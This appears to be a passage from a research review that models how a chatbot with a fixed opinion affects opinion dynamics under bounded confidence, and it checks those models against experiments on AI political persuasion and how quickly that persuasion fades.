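The gap between two people's opinions can widen before it closes. Suppose two people talk only to an assistant whose opinion stays at 0.9. One starts at 0.3 and gives the assistant's opinion a weight of 0.01, and the other starts at 0.5 and gives it a weight of 0.3. After one round they are at 0.306 and 0.62, so the gap has grown from 0.2 to 0.314. It closes later, but an experiment that stopped after one round would show only the widening.

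The conclusion also fails if some people are stubborn and others are not. Suppose the person at 0.3 puts half their weight on their original opinion, a tenth on the assistant's and the rest on their current opinion. That person settles at 0.4. Someone who starts at 0.5 with no stubbornness ends up at 0.9, the assistant's opinion, so the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.5 and stays there. If both are equally stubborn, they settle at 0.4 and about 0.57. Both opinions have then moved up and the gap has narrowed slightly, so they have shifted together without polarising.

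Finally, the formula leaves out people who move away from their opponents' beliefs. Low and Melatos (2021), in *Discerning media bias within a network of political allies and opponents*, simulated people who all watch the same coin tosses and try to work out how biased the coin is. The tosses stand for something like a newspaper's daily editorials. After each toss, people revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard method for updating on evidence, and then move towards the beliefs of their allies and away from those of their opponents. Some people settle on the wrong answer, often sooner than others settle on the right one. Some never settle, for example because two of their allies are opponents of each other. The simulation shows that a shared signal need not produce agreement if hostility between people is strong enough, although the coin is not strictly a fixed source, since its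 results vary.

### How a fixed source can split a group

Bounded confidence allows a different kind of failure, because the source or other people can now fall outside a person's confidence range. Three people start at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 with a confidence range of 0.25, and the source is at 0.9. Anyone with the source in range follows the formula above, with the average taken over the people within their range. Everyone else moves to the average of the people within their own range.

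With no source, the three move to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in the first round. They can then all hear one another, and in the second round they agree on 0.5.

When the source is present, only person 3 hears it at first. Persons 1 and 2 still move to 0.4 and 0.5 in the first round, whatever the source weight is. Person 3 moves to 0.6 + 0.3β, and the outcome depends on how far that is from the source on one side and person 2 on the other.

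With β = 0.1, person 3 moves to 0.63. This is 0.27 from the source, so person 3 no longer hears it, and neither does anyone else. The three average their opinions and stay at 0.51 permanently, so the source has shifted the outcome by 0.01.

With β = 0.6, person 3 moves to 0.78, which is 0.28 from person 2, so persons 2 and 3 stop listening to each other. Persons 1 and 2 settle at 0.45, while person 3 covers 60 per cent of the remaining distance to 0.9 in every round. The source has pulled away the person who linked it to the others, and so has split a group that would otherwise have agreed.

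A source weight between these two gives a third result. With β = 0.3, person 3 stays within reach of both sides:

| Round | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Who hears the source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.700 | Person 3 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.690 | Person 3 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.530 | 0.687 | Person 3 |
| 3 | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.659 | Person 3 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.683 | Person 3 |
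| 5 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.705 | Person 3 |
| 6 | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.724 | Person 3 |
| 7 | 0.674 | 0.674 | 0.742 | Everyone |
| 8 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.758 | Everyone |

For three rounds, the other two people draw person 3 slightly away from the source, and at round 3 person 3 is only just within its range. After that, person 3 draws the other two upwards. At round 7 they also come within range of the source, and from then on all three approach 0.9.

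Varying the weight produces three outcomes. Below about 0.28, the source loses its only listener and the group agrees on an opinion between 0.5 and 0.59. From about 0.28 to 0.5, all three people end up following the source. Above 0.5, only one does, so doubling the weight from 0.3 to 0.6 reduces the source's followers from three to one.

With β = 0.6, the two people left behind also end up further from the source than they would have been without it, at 0.45 instead of 0.5. They end lower because neither of them hears person 3 after the first round, and person 3's opinion would have raised the group's average. A researcher who surveyed them and a similar group that had no assistant might mistake this for a backlash, even though the two were never hostile to the source and never heard it.

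The average opinion shows little of this. It ends at 0.51, 0.9 and 0.6 for weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. At the highest weight, a gap of 0.45 opens within the group, but the group's average is 0.1 higher than that of the group with no source.

The result also depends on how open people are. If the range were 0.6 instead of 0.25, all three would hear the source from the start. Nobody could fall out of range afterwards, so even a tiny weight would eventually bring everyone to 0.9. If the range stayed at 0.25 but the source were at 1, nobody would ever hear it, so its weight would make no difference.

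### Radical groups and charismatic leaders

Research on fixed sources under bounded confidence predates chatbots and began with extremists and leaders. *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders* (Hegselmann, 2014) adds a group of "radicals" to the Hegselmann-Krause model. The radicals all hold the same opinion, for example 0.9, and have a confidence range of zero, so their opinion never changes. Everyone else, the "normals", adopts the average of all opinions within their confidence range, including those of any radicals.

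The same equations describe a group of radicals and a charismatic leader, because one leader who counts as much as five ordinary people has the same effect on a listener as five radicals who share the leader's opinion. The number of radicals therefore measures the strength of the source, and an assistant that people trust more than their friends can be modelled in the same way.

In this version, the source weight depends on how many radicals and normals a person hears. If m radicals and k normals are within someone's range, the radicals' share of the new opinion is m/(m + k). Five radicals have a weight of one third for a person who hears ten normals, but only one ninth for a person who hears forty. The constant β in the three-person example suits someone who consults an assistant the same amount no matter how many friends they talk to. It isn't obvious which version describes real users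 better.

Hegselmann first compared single runs that each had 50 normals, a range of 0.2 and the same starting opinions. When he added five radicals at 0.9, they influenced some normals directly and others through intermediaries. In round 4 this chain broke, and the radicals could no longer influence the normals beyond the break. The mechanism is the same as in the three-person example, but the chain has more links.

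He then varied the confidence range from 0.01 to 0.5 and the number of radicals from 1 to 50, for 2,500 combinations, and counted how many normals ended at the radicals' opinion. For some confidence ranges, adding radicals steadily but only mildly reduced the number of converts. For others, the number of converts was zero with a few radicals, jumped to include all the normals with somewhat more radicals, and fell again with more still. The source weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 illustrate these three zones.

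A stronger source can win fewer followers because it affects its nearest listeners first and can reach people further away only through them. If these listeners move slowly towards the source's opinion, they stay in contact with the people behind them and bring them along, but if they move quickly, they arrive alone. The result therefore depends on the pull on the nearest listeners relative to the pull on everyone behind them, and a stronger source directly increases only the first.

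Hegselmann also considered a variant in which radicals make people less open-minded, because people average their confidence ranges as well as their opinions. Someone with a range of 0.2 who hears ten people with that range (including themselves) and five radicals with a range of zero ends the round with a range of about 0.13. In the simulations, this narrowing mostly hurt the radicals, even though it stopped their listeners from hearing moderate voices. The sudden switch to total conversion occurred only at much wider starting ranges, because people with narrower ranges lost contact with the radicals or with the people who would have drawn them towards the radicals.

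Hegselmann ran each combination once, always starting with the 50 normals evenly spaced across the scale. He argued that this spacing is typical of random starts but warned that its regularity could hide the effects of chance clusters. He had not yet checked whether the outcome depends on the number of radicals or on their proportion.

Hegselmann and Krause developed the idea in a longer paper in 2015. They treated radical groups and charismatic leaders as examples of a constant signal, which can have any strength but influences only people whose opinions are close enough to it. This is the closest the older literature comes to a model of an assistant with a fixed view. They too found that a stronger signal can have less effect. The number of final groups depends on the confidence range and the number of stubborn participants in a way that Proskurnikov and Tempo call "highly non-trivial and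 counter-intuitive".

The path each opinion takes is hard to predict, but if everyone has the same range and there is one fixed source, each person ends either at the source's opinion or more than ε away from it, apart from exact ties. To see why, suppose that opinions have settled, and consider the person with the lowest one. If that person heard anyone higher, including the source, they would still be moving up, so they must hear only people who share their opinion. Setting those people aside and repeating the argument for the next-lowest opinion covers everyone below the source, and the same argument starting from the highest opinion covers everyone above it. A permanent compromise between the source and its listeners is therefore impossible in this model. Real people often partly agree with a source they use, which suggests that a realistic model should also include some stubbornness.

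In an earlier model by Hegselmann and Krause, from 2006, "truth seekers" give some weight to a true value on the scale however far they are from it, while everyone else listens only to people within range. Proskurnikov and Tempo note that the true value is in effect an external signal, and nothing in the equations requires it to be true. If person 3 in the three-person example responded to the source as a truth seeker responds to the true value, a weight of 0.1 would be enough to bring everyone to 0.9, because person 3 would always hear the source and would move slowly enough to keep the other two in range. In the original example, everyone ended at 0.51 with the same weight.

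### A source in the middle

The sources considered so far have had opinions near one end of the scale. Developers may prefer an assistant to take a middle position on contested questions. In the model, a source with a middle position can reduce polarisation if its influence is not too strong.

Six people start at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, each with a range of 0.24. Without a source they polarise, with three ending at 0.313 and three at 0.687. If a fixed source is added at 0.5, only the people at 0.4 and 0.6 can hear it at the start.

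With a source weight of 0.3, these two move to 0.43 and 0.57 in the first round. Their outer neighbours, still at 0.2 and 0.8, are each 0.23 away, just within range. The outer people therefore stay linked to them and move inwards, and all six end at 0.5, whereas without the source the population would have divided.

With a weight of 0.6, the middle two move to 0.46 and 0.54. Each is then 0.26 from its outer neighbour, so those links break in the first round. The population ends in three pairs, at 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85. The moderate source therefore produces fragmentation instead of polarisation, and the outer pairs end up further apart than the two camps would have been without it.

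The source's position alone therefore doesn't determine whether it unites or divides people. Glass and Glass (2020), in *Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics*, reached a similar conclusion from simulations with more than one stubborn group. In many cases, the most successful group was intermediate in both size and extremity. Stubborn groups often moderated the rest of the population instead of polarising it.

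### Mass media and zealots

Several other modellers extended the pairwise model of Deffuant and colleagues to the mass media by adding a broadcaster whose opinion never changes. Low and Melatos review this work and pick out two results that surprised the modellers. A media organisation that broadcasts its message too often convinces fewer people than one that broadcasts less often, and under some conditions the media slow or prevent agreement among their audience.

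The penalty for excessive strength appears in both the pairwise model and the Hegselmann-Krause model, which suggests that it comes from bounded confidence rather than simultaneous updating.

An assistant also has more influence on someone who consults it ten times a day between conversations with friends than on someone who consults it once a week, even if each answer is equally persuasive. If a person moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards a source's opinion at each contact, ten contacts in a row cover about 65 per cent of the original distance. Frequent contact can therefore make a source strong enough to detach its listeners from their friends, even if no single answer is unusually persuasive.

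Brooks and colleagues cite two findings about fixed sources, also called "zealots", in networks where people hear only their neighbours. Adding zealots to the Hegselmann-Krause model changes both the number of final groups and the size of the largest one. Adding more zealots does not steadily increase the number of people who end up agreeing with them. The effect that Hegselmann found in a population where everyone can potentially hear everyone else therefore also occurs in networks with fewer links.

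The main contribution of Brooks and colleagues is to replace the sharp cut-off with a gradual one. The weight that one person gives another in their model is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(γ(d² − δ)))

where d is the distance between the two opinions, δ is the squared distance at which the weight falls to one half, and γ determines how steep the fall is. With γ = 0, distance makes no difference and the model is plain averaging. As γ grows, the model approaches one with a sharp cut-off.

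For a cut-off around 0.25, δ is 0.0625. With γ = 100, a listener gives a weight of about 0.90 to a source 0.2 away and about 0.00006 to a source 0.4 away. In the three-person example, the abandoned pair is 0.45 away from the source and gives it a weight below one millionth.

These weights are tiny but never zero. If only one participant in a connected network never moves, everyone else must therefore converge to that participant's opinion, because the person furthest from it is always pulled towards it and never away. As in the model of Alvim and colleagues, discounting distant opinions is not enough by itself to divide people permanently, but if the weights fall steeply with distance, the division may last so long that it is indistinguishable from a permanent one. For predictions about real populations, how fast attention declines with distance probably matters more than whether it ever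 reaches zero.

Random changes of opinion also weaken the division. *Noisy bounded confidence models for opinion dynamics* (2020) gives each ordinary person's opinion a small random push at every moment, in addition to the pull of opinions within range. The radicals' opinions stay fixed, and the radicals can also represent advertising or other outside influences. The random pushes can bring someone who has moved out of the source's range back into it.

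*Macroscopic Noisy Bounded Confidence Models with Distributed Radical Opinions* (2019) studies radicals in a very large population with noise of this kind. A group forms around the radicals' average opinion, and increasing the radicals' share of the population mainly makes groups form sooner. Enough noise prevents groups from forming and keeps opinions spread almost evenly over the scale, although the paper's theorem requires much more noise than the simulations needed. The radicals' strength seems to affect the timing more than the outcome, unlike in Hegselmann's results. A source may therefore lose followers by being too strong only in populations whose opinions are otherwise rather steady.

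*Opinion Dynamics with Manipulative Agents* (Bautista, 2025) distinguishes sources with a constant message from those that change position while keeping the people who already rely on them. Chen and Zaman show that, under bounded confidence, a source that starts near its listeners and shifts its position gradually can influence people whom a distant fixed source never would.

### A model built for chatbots

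Li and colleagues released one of the first opinion models designed for chatbots as a preprint in 2023 and published it in 2026. They gave the chatbot a constant opinion, reasoning that a single user has a negligible effect on what it tells people. The model extends the Hegselmann-Krause rule and divides the population into three types of user.

- Non-users listen only to people within their confidence range.
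- Partial users listen to people within range, and also to the chatbot if its opinion is within range.
- Full users adopt the chatbot's opinion at once, however far it is from their own, and listen to nobody else.

For the first two types, the update has the form

x(t+1) = k × x(t) + (1 − k) × A

Here k is the weight a person keeps on their current opinion, which the simulation draws at random between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues call it stubbornness, but it only slows people down. It differs from λ, which ties people to their original opinion for good. A is a weighted average of the opinions the person hears, in which each neighbour's weight, or "authority", is the share of the rest of the population that the neighbour has links with. For a partial user with the chatbot in range,

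A = (the sum of authority × opinion over neighbours in range + chatbot's opinion) / (the sum of their authorities + 1)

The 1 is the chatbot's authority, which is the highest possible value because a chatbot could in principle talk to everyone. Suppose a partial user hears ten neighbours, each linked to a tenth of the population. Their authorities add up to 1, so the chatbot gets as much weight as all ten together. If this user keeps half of their weight on their current opinion, the source weight β is 0.25.

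Full users add to the chatbot's influence indirectly. They always hold the chatbot's opinion, but other people treat them as ordinary neighbours. A non-user with several full users among their friends therefore hears the chatbot's opinion repeatedly without ever using the chatbot.

Li and colleagues placed the population on a random network and added random events that sometimes disturb people's opinions. They tried eleven confidence ranges, eleven chatbot opinions and every mixture of the three user types in steps of ten percentage points. They ran each of the 7,986 combinations 100 times. They measured opinions from −1 to 1, so this report halves their distances to fit a scale of 0 to 1.

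The best-known result is that opinions are 38.6 per cent more diverse when everybody is a partial user than when nobody uses the chatbot. Diversity here means the standard deviation of final opinions, which averages 0.185 in the first case and about 0.134 in the second. It is zero when everyone is a full user, because full users copy the chatbot.

A higher standard deviation does not demonstrate polarisation, as the comparison of Town A and Town B showed. A standard deviation of about 0.185 could come from two equal camps at 0.315 and 0.685, or from a population with 86 per cent of people at 0.5 and 7 per cent at each end of the scale.

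Each of the two averages also combines 121 settings, covering every confidence range and every chatbot opinion across the full scale. An overall rise of 38.6 per cent could come from a large effect in some settings and no effect, or even a fall, in others. It doesn't show how a chatbot with a given opinion would affect a population with a given confidence range.

Li and colleagues counted opinion groups, which is closer to the definition of polarisation. They found more groups when everyone was a non-user or a partial user than when everyone was a full user. But full users agree by assumption, so this comparison cannot show that partial use causes polarisation. That would require partial use to leave two large groups in settings where non-use leaves one.

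The paper also lists the average settings that led to one group, two groups and the largest number of groups:

| Final outcome | Confidence range | Non-users | Partial users | Full users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 0.07 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| Two groups | 0.46 | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| Most groups | 0 | 23% | 71% | 6% |

Two groups therefore appeared in some settings, but the mechanism of the three-person example probably does not explain them. A range of 0.46 covers nearly half the scale, and ranges that wide normally produce consensus in bounded-confidence models. Li and colleagues also report that wider ranges lead to consensus overall, so it is odd that the settings that produced one group have a much narrower range than those that produced two. Full users may partly explain this, since the rules fix almost a third of the population at the chatbot's opinion in the two-group settings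 and nearly half in the one-group settings.

The average chatbot opinion was in the middle of the scale both in settings with one opinion group and in settings with two. The chatbots in those settings could have been moderate, or half could equally have been at one extreme and half at the other, since the two would cancel out. The averages therefore don't show whether the chatbots that divided people were moderate or extreme.

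The number of groups was highest at a range of zero, where people ignore everyone who doesn't already agree with them exactly. A population with random starting opinions is then fragmented with or without a chatbot, so we can learn little about the chatbot's effect from this result.

The evidence for a shared shift is stronger. Li and colleagues varied five settings, and only the chatbot's opinion was significantly related to how far the population's average moved. When they fixed the chatbot at the bottom of the scale, opinions fell. Occasionally adding pairs of participants with fixed opposing, neutral or random opinions reduced the fall, and the three kinds worked about equally well on average, though this goes beyond a single source. The model's prediction about which way a chatbot moves opinion is therefore fairly clear, but its prediction about whether the chatbot divides people is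 much less certain.

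## Whether people discount chatbots whose views are far from their own

Under bounded confidence, which allows a fixed source to divide a population, a chatbot should not move a person's opinion at all if its own opinion lies outside that person's confidence range, ε. Since 2024, several experiments have measured how far a conversation with a chatbot moves people's opinions, and some report separate results for people who disagreed with the chatbot at the start. The researchers designed these experiments to measure persuasion, not to test opinion models, but the results are also evidence about the models.

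### What each assumption predicts

Suppose a chatbot argues for a position at 1 and a person starts at distance d from it. If people heed the chatbot whatever it argues, one conversation moves the person by β × d, so the most opposed people move furthest. With a sharp cut-off, movement grows with distance up to ε and then drops to zero. Under the gradual discounting that Brooks and colleagues proposed, movement rises with distance, peaks and then fades away.

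The table gives the movement in points on a 100-point scale, for a source weight of 0.15 and a confidence range of 0.4. The last column uses the formula of Brooks and colleagues with δ = 0.16 and γ = 20.

| Distance from the chatbot | Everyone heeds it | Sharp cut-off | Gradual discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | 10.5 | 0 | 0.0 |
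| 0.9 | 13.5 | 0 | 0.0 |

The table's columns barely differ for people whose views start close to the chatbot's, so the useful evidence comes from people who disagree with it. They might also move further from the chatbot's view, which researchers call a backfire effect. The table would show this as a negative number.

People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one next time, even if nobody has argued with them, so a fair test compares opponents who talked to the chatbot with opponents who didn't. The average shift can also hide a confidence range that only some people have. If 60 per cent of opponents moved by 25 points and the rest ignored the chatbot, the average would be 15 points, the same as if everyone had moved by 15.

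### Arguments about policy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

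Agreement rose by 9.4 points on average, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed with the statement at the start. With the combination of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated to be the most persuasive, the increases were 15.9 and 26.5 points. If people had a narrow confidence range, those who disagreed at the start would have moved least.

The results are close to what a constant source weight would produce. For example, if the average participant started at 50 and the average opponent at 25, the chatbot moved the average participant 19 per cent of the way to 100 and the average opponent 20 per cent.

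*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, as well as professional canvassers and members of the public. The persuaders argued by text for one of ten UK policy positions, and the people they talked to did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Across the first two of the four studies, the AI models moved opinions by about 14 points relative to a non-political chat. The debaters moved them by 8.3 points, although they had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

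The AI models' lead over human persuaders was larger among people who initially agreed less with the position. It was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th, though people who already agree also have less room to move. Of those who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders. Some of the roughly half who did not change sides may have ignored the AI altogether.

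The human persuaders also won over a fair number of opponents. This suggests that people also don't automatically ignore a stranger whose views are far from their own, at least once the two are talking.

People without a firm view respond to arguments from either direction. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Average belief changed substantially in the direction the model argued, whether for or against. Someone at 0.5 is 0.5 away from each end of the scale, so a confidence range of 0.4 would have blocked the influence of a chatbot arguing from either end.

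### Candidates and parties

Loyalty to a candidate might be harder to shift than an opinion on policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters to a chatbot that argued for one of two candidates, shortly before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland.

More than 2,000 people in the American experiment talked to a chatbot for about six minutes. According to the think tank AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved more than two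 points towards Trump. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger.

Both camps therefore moved towards the candidate they opposed when the chatbot favoured that candidate. People whose chatbot favoured their own candidate became somewhat firmer in their support. If everyone in the country had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, both camps would have moved towards Harris. The gap between them would have narrowed, provided that her supporters moved by less than 3.9 points.

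Participants' stated vote choices showed a similar pattern. After talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, people were 2.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her, and the increase did not differ significantly between the two camps. The pro-Trump chatbot produced a 1.4-point increase for Trump, also with no significant difference between camps. Lin and colleagues think two processes may explain why the effects were similar. The chatbots changed preferences mostly among opponents. They also made people keener to vote, mostly among supporters, which a model that represents each person's opinion as a single number leaves out.

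In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats each a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, without telling them about its leaning. In one of two tasks, participants discussed two obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative version moved both parties in a conservative direction by almost exactly the same amount. Compared with the neutral version, it multiplied the odds of a more conservative shift by about four in each party.

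In other cases the biased versions had no detectable effect. The conservative version did not significantly increase Republicans' support for conservative topics, probably because they already supported those topics. The liberal version increased support for liberal topics no more than the neutral one did, and the neutral one had itself moved both parties in a liberal direction.

In the other task, participants divided a city budget between four services and revised it after discussing it with the chatbot. The largest changes came from people whose chatbot had the opposite political leaning. Democrats with the conservative version cut education by 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal version raised education by 5.0 and cut public safety by 6.6. But party membership is only a rough measure of how far a person's views are from the chatbot's,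 and many people probably had no firm opinion on the obscure topics. The study is better evidence against the idea that people automatically reject the other side's views than for any particular value of ε.

A much smaller experiment compared disagreement with agreement directly. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, asked 83 people, recruited as students, whether economic growth helps environmental protection. Each then discussed it for five to ten rounds with a chatbot that always disagreed, always agreed or gave both sides.

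Of the participants whose chatbot disagreed with them, 59 per cent changed their stated position, compared with 31 per cent of those with the balanced chatbot and 33 per cent of those with the agreeing one. Only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. The measure is also noisy, because it counts a move from "agree" to "not sure" as a change. A third of those with the agreeing chatbot changed position even though it had supported everything they argued, so much of the movement probably had little to do with persuasion. Still, the study gives no sign that people held their positions more firmly when a chatbot opposed them.

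### Why opponents keep listening

The models represent a source only as a number on a scale. A chatbot also gives reasons, and these seem to account for most of its influence. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to the length and speed of a human persuader, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it lost its lead over debaters who had trained against the AI. The number of claims predicted how persuasive each type of persuader was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

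Removing the facts has a similar effect. In Canada, the chatbot that argued for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people intending to vote for him by 7.2 points when it could use facts and evidence, but by only 2.5 points when it had to avoid them. *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on talking people out of conspiracy theories, tested several versions of the chatbot's instructions. Only the version that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument produced clearly different results from the standard one. People may therefore still discount a chatbot that merely states an opinion far from their own, and bounded confidence could describe how people respond to bare opinions better than how they respond to arguments.

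Knowing that the arguments come from a machine does not seem to make people less receptive. *Just the Facts* also includes a version in which participants learned beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them, and this did not detectably weaken the effect. Participants in the election experiments knew this too, according to Nature Asia (2025). In other experiments, described in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people who believed that an AI had written an opposing message were more receptive to it and more willing to look for further information about the opposing view. The confidence range may therefore be wider for an AI than for another person, which would be a reason to give the two separate values in a model.

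Users may also fail to notice how far an assistant's views are from their own. In the study by Fisher and colleagues, about 81 per cent of first questions on the obscure topics were about what the topic was, and only about 6 per cent of participants asked for the chatbot's opinion. Participants who recognised the chatbot's bias were influenced no less than the others, although this is only a correlation. People can discount a source for holding distant views only if they have some idea what its views are. This is much easier to work out with a campaigner than with an assistant that appears to be explaining something.

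### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most of these experiments involve a single conversation arranged for the study. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied something closer to everyday use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks and randomly divided them into three groups. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

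Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which corresponds to 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

Bounded confidence is unlikely to be the main reason the first figure is so small. Although the covert chatbot always took the opposing side, an open argument moved people ten times as far. A likelier explanation is that people seldom discuss a particular economic policy with a chatbot unless somebody asks them to. The covert chatbot may also have argued less forcefully because it had to fit its case into a conversation about something else.

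Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This seems right for assistants that people use mainly for things other than politics. It may not hold for campaign chatbots that contact voters first, or for people who regularly ask an assistant about politics.

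A chatbot that leans one way without arguing for anything may have even less influence. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models explicitly instructed to argue for a side had a large and statistically significant effect. They moved people towards that side whether it was liberal or conservative, so there was no backfire. When the same models only provided information, they had no detectable effect, and the data ruled out even the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

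### How quickly the effects fade

Much of the change in opinion disappears within weeks. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the election experiments, about a third remained after more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

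The longest follow-up comes from the comparison with human persuaders. In September 2026 the researchers asked participants in the policy experiments for their opinions again, usually about ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, AI raised far more money for charity than professional canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

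The AI's effect seems to fade more slowly as time passes. If 60 per cent of the remaining effect disappeared every month, only about 0.01 per cent would be left after ten months, but 14 per cent remained. The 60 and 14 per cent figures come from different experiments with different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small part of the change may be fairly permanent.

Fading works much like stubbornness, so even a source that everyone heeds may never bring people all the way to its own opinion. Suppose each conversation moves a person by a share β of the distance to the chatbot, and a share r of the accumulated change survives until the next conversation. If the person started at a distance d, repeated conversations settle into a pattern in which the total movement immediately after each one is

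β × d / (1 − r(1 − β))

If β = 0.2 and the person talks to the chatbot every four weeks, with 40 per cent of the effect surviving until the next conversation, the person never gets more than 29 per cent of the way to the chatbot's position. With weekly conversations and the same rate of fading, the limit is 55 per cent. The person moves all the way to the chatbot's position only if nothing fades (r = 1).

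The formula assumes that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first and that its effect fades as quickly, but both assumptions may be wrong. People might tire of hearing the same case, or each conversation might reinforce what remained of the last one's effect. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question. The eight-week experiment does not settle it, because the covert chatbot made its arguments only when the topic came up.

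Effects also fade faster on some parts of an attitude than on others. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, while attempts to increase it had no detectable effect. Someone whose opinion has drifted back may therefore still hold it less firmly than before.

### Whether distance affects whom people consult

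Defenders of bounded confidence can reply that these experiments don't test whether people would choose to talk to a chatbot whose views are far from their own. Deffuant and colleagues based the confidence range on the idea that people with very different views don't discuss them at all. In a persuasion experiment, the researchers choose the chatbot and pay people to talk to it, so participants have little chance to avoid one they disagree with.

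Political scientists similarly distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it, and *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to chatbots. The experiments show that many people accept the arguments they receive from a chatbot whose views are far from their own. But if people with distant views never consult the chatbot, the population will behave as if everyone had a narrow confidence range.

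Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and some of these conversations are about politics, according to the 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues. But the political share may be small. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, mentions a case in which only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

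The 73 were about 0.9 per cent of the 8,000. If each of them had moved by 15 points and nobody else had moved, the average opinion of the 8,000 would have changed by 0.14 points. The 0.9 per cent figure is second-hand, and it shows a general reluctance to talk politics with a machine, but not that people avoided the AI because they expected it to disagree.

The experiment by Song and colleagues offers some support for the idea that people avoid chatbots that disagree with them. Participants trusted the disagreeing chatbot significantly less than the other two, even though it changed more minds, so people who can choose between assistants might not return to it. But reporting low trust in a survey is not the same as deciding to stop using an assistant, and the study was too short to observe such a decision.

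Other evidence suggests the opposite. Most people don't choose an assistant for its politics. They use it for work, homework or recipes, and a political question may come up once they are already using it. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could have left after two exchanges without losing pay, but they stayed for seven on average. However, they had volunteered for a study, and the researchers doubt that people would keep up such demanding discussions elsewhere.

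There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if chatbots were as persuasive in the real world as in studies, their effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of such effects. This fits the idea that few people have conversations like those in the studies, but it does not show whether the distance between a chatbot's views and their own deters them. A change of one or two points in national opinion would also be difficult to separate from the effects of other news.

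### What this implies for ε and β

The results for opponents give a rough range for the source weight, β, in a single conversation. Each chatbot in the table argued for one end of a 100-point scale, and its opponents started on average in the other half, 50 to 100 points from the chatbot's position. Dividing their movement by these distances gives the range.

| Conversation | Movement of opponents | Implied β |
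|---|---|---|
| Chatbot arguing for a UK policy statement | 15.2 points | 0.15 to 0.30 |
| Trump supporters with a pro-Harris chatbot | 3.9 points | 0.04 to 0.08 |
| Harris supporters with a pro-Trump chatbot | Just over 2 points | 0.02 to 0.04 |

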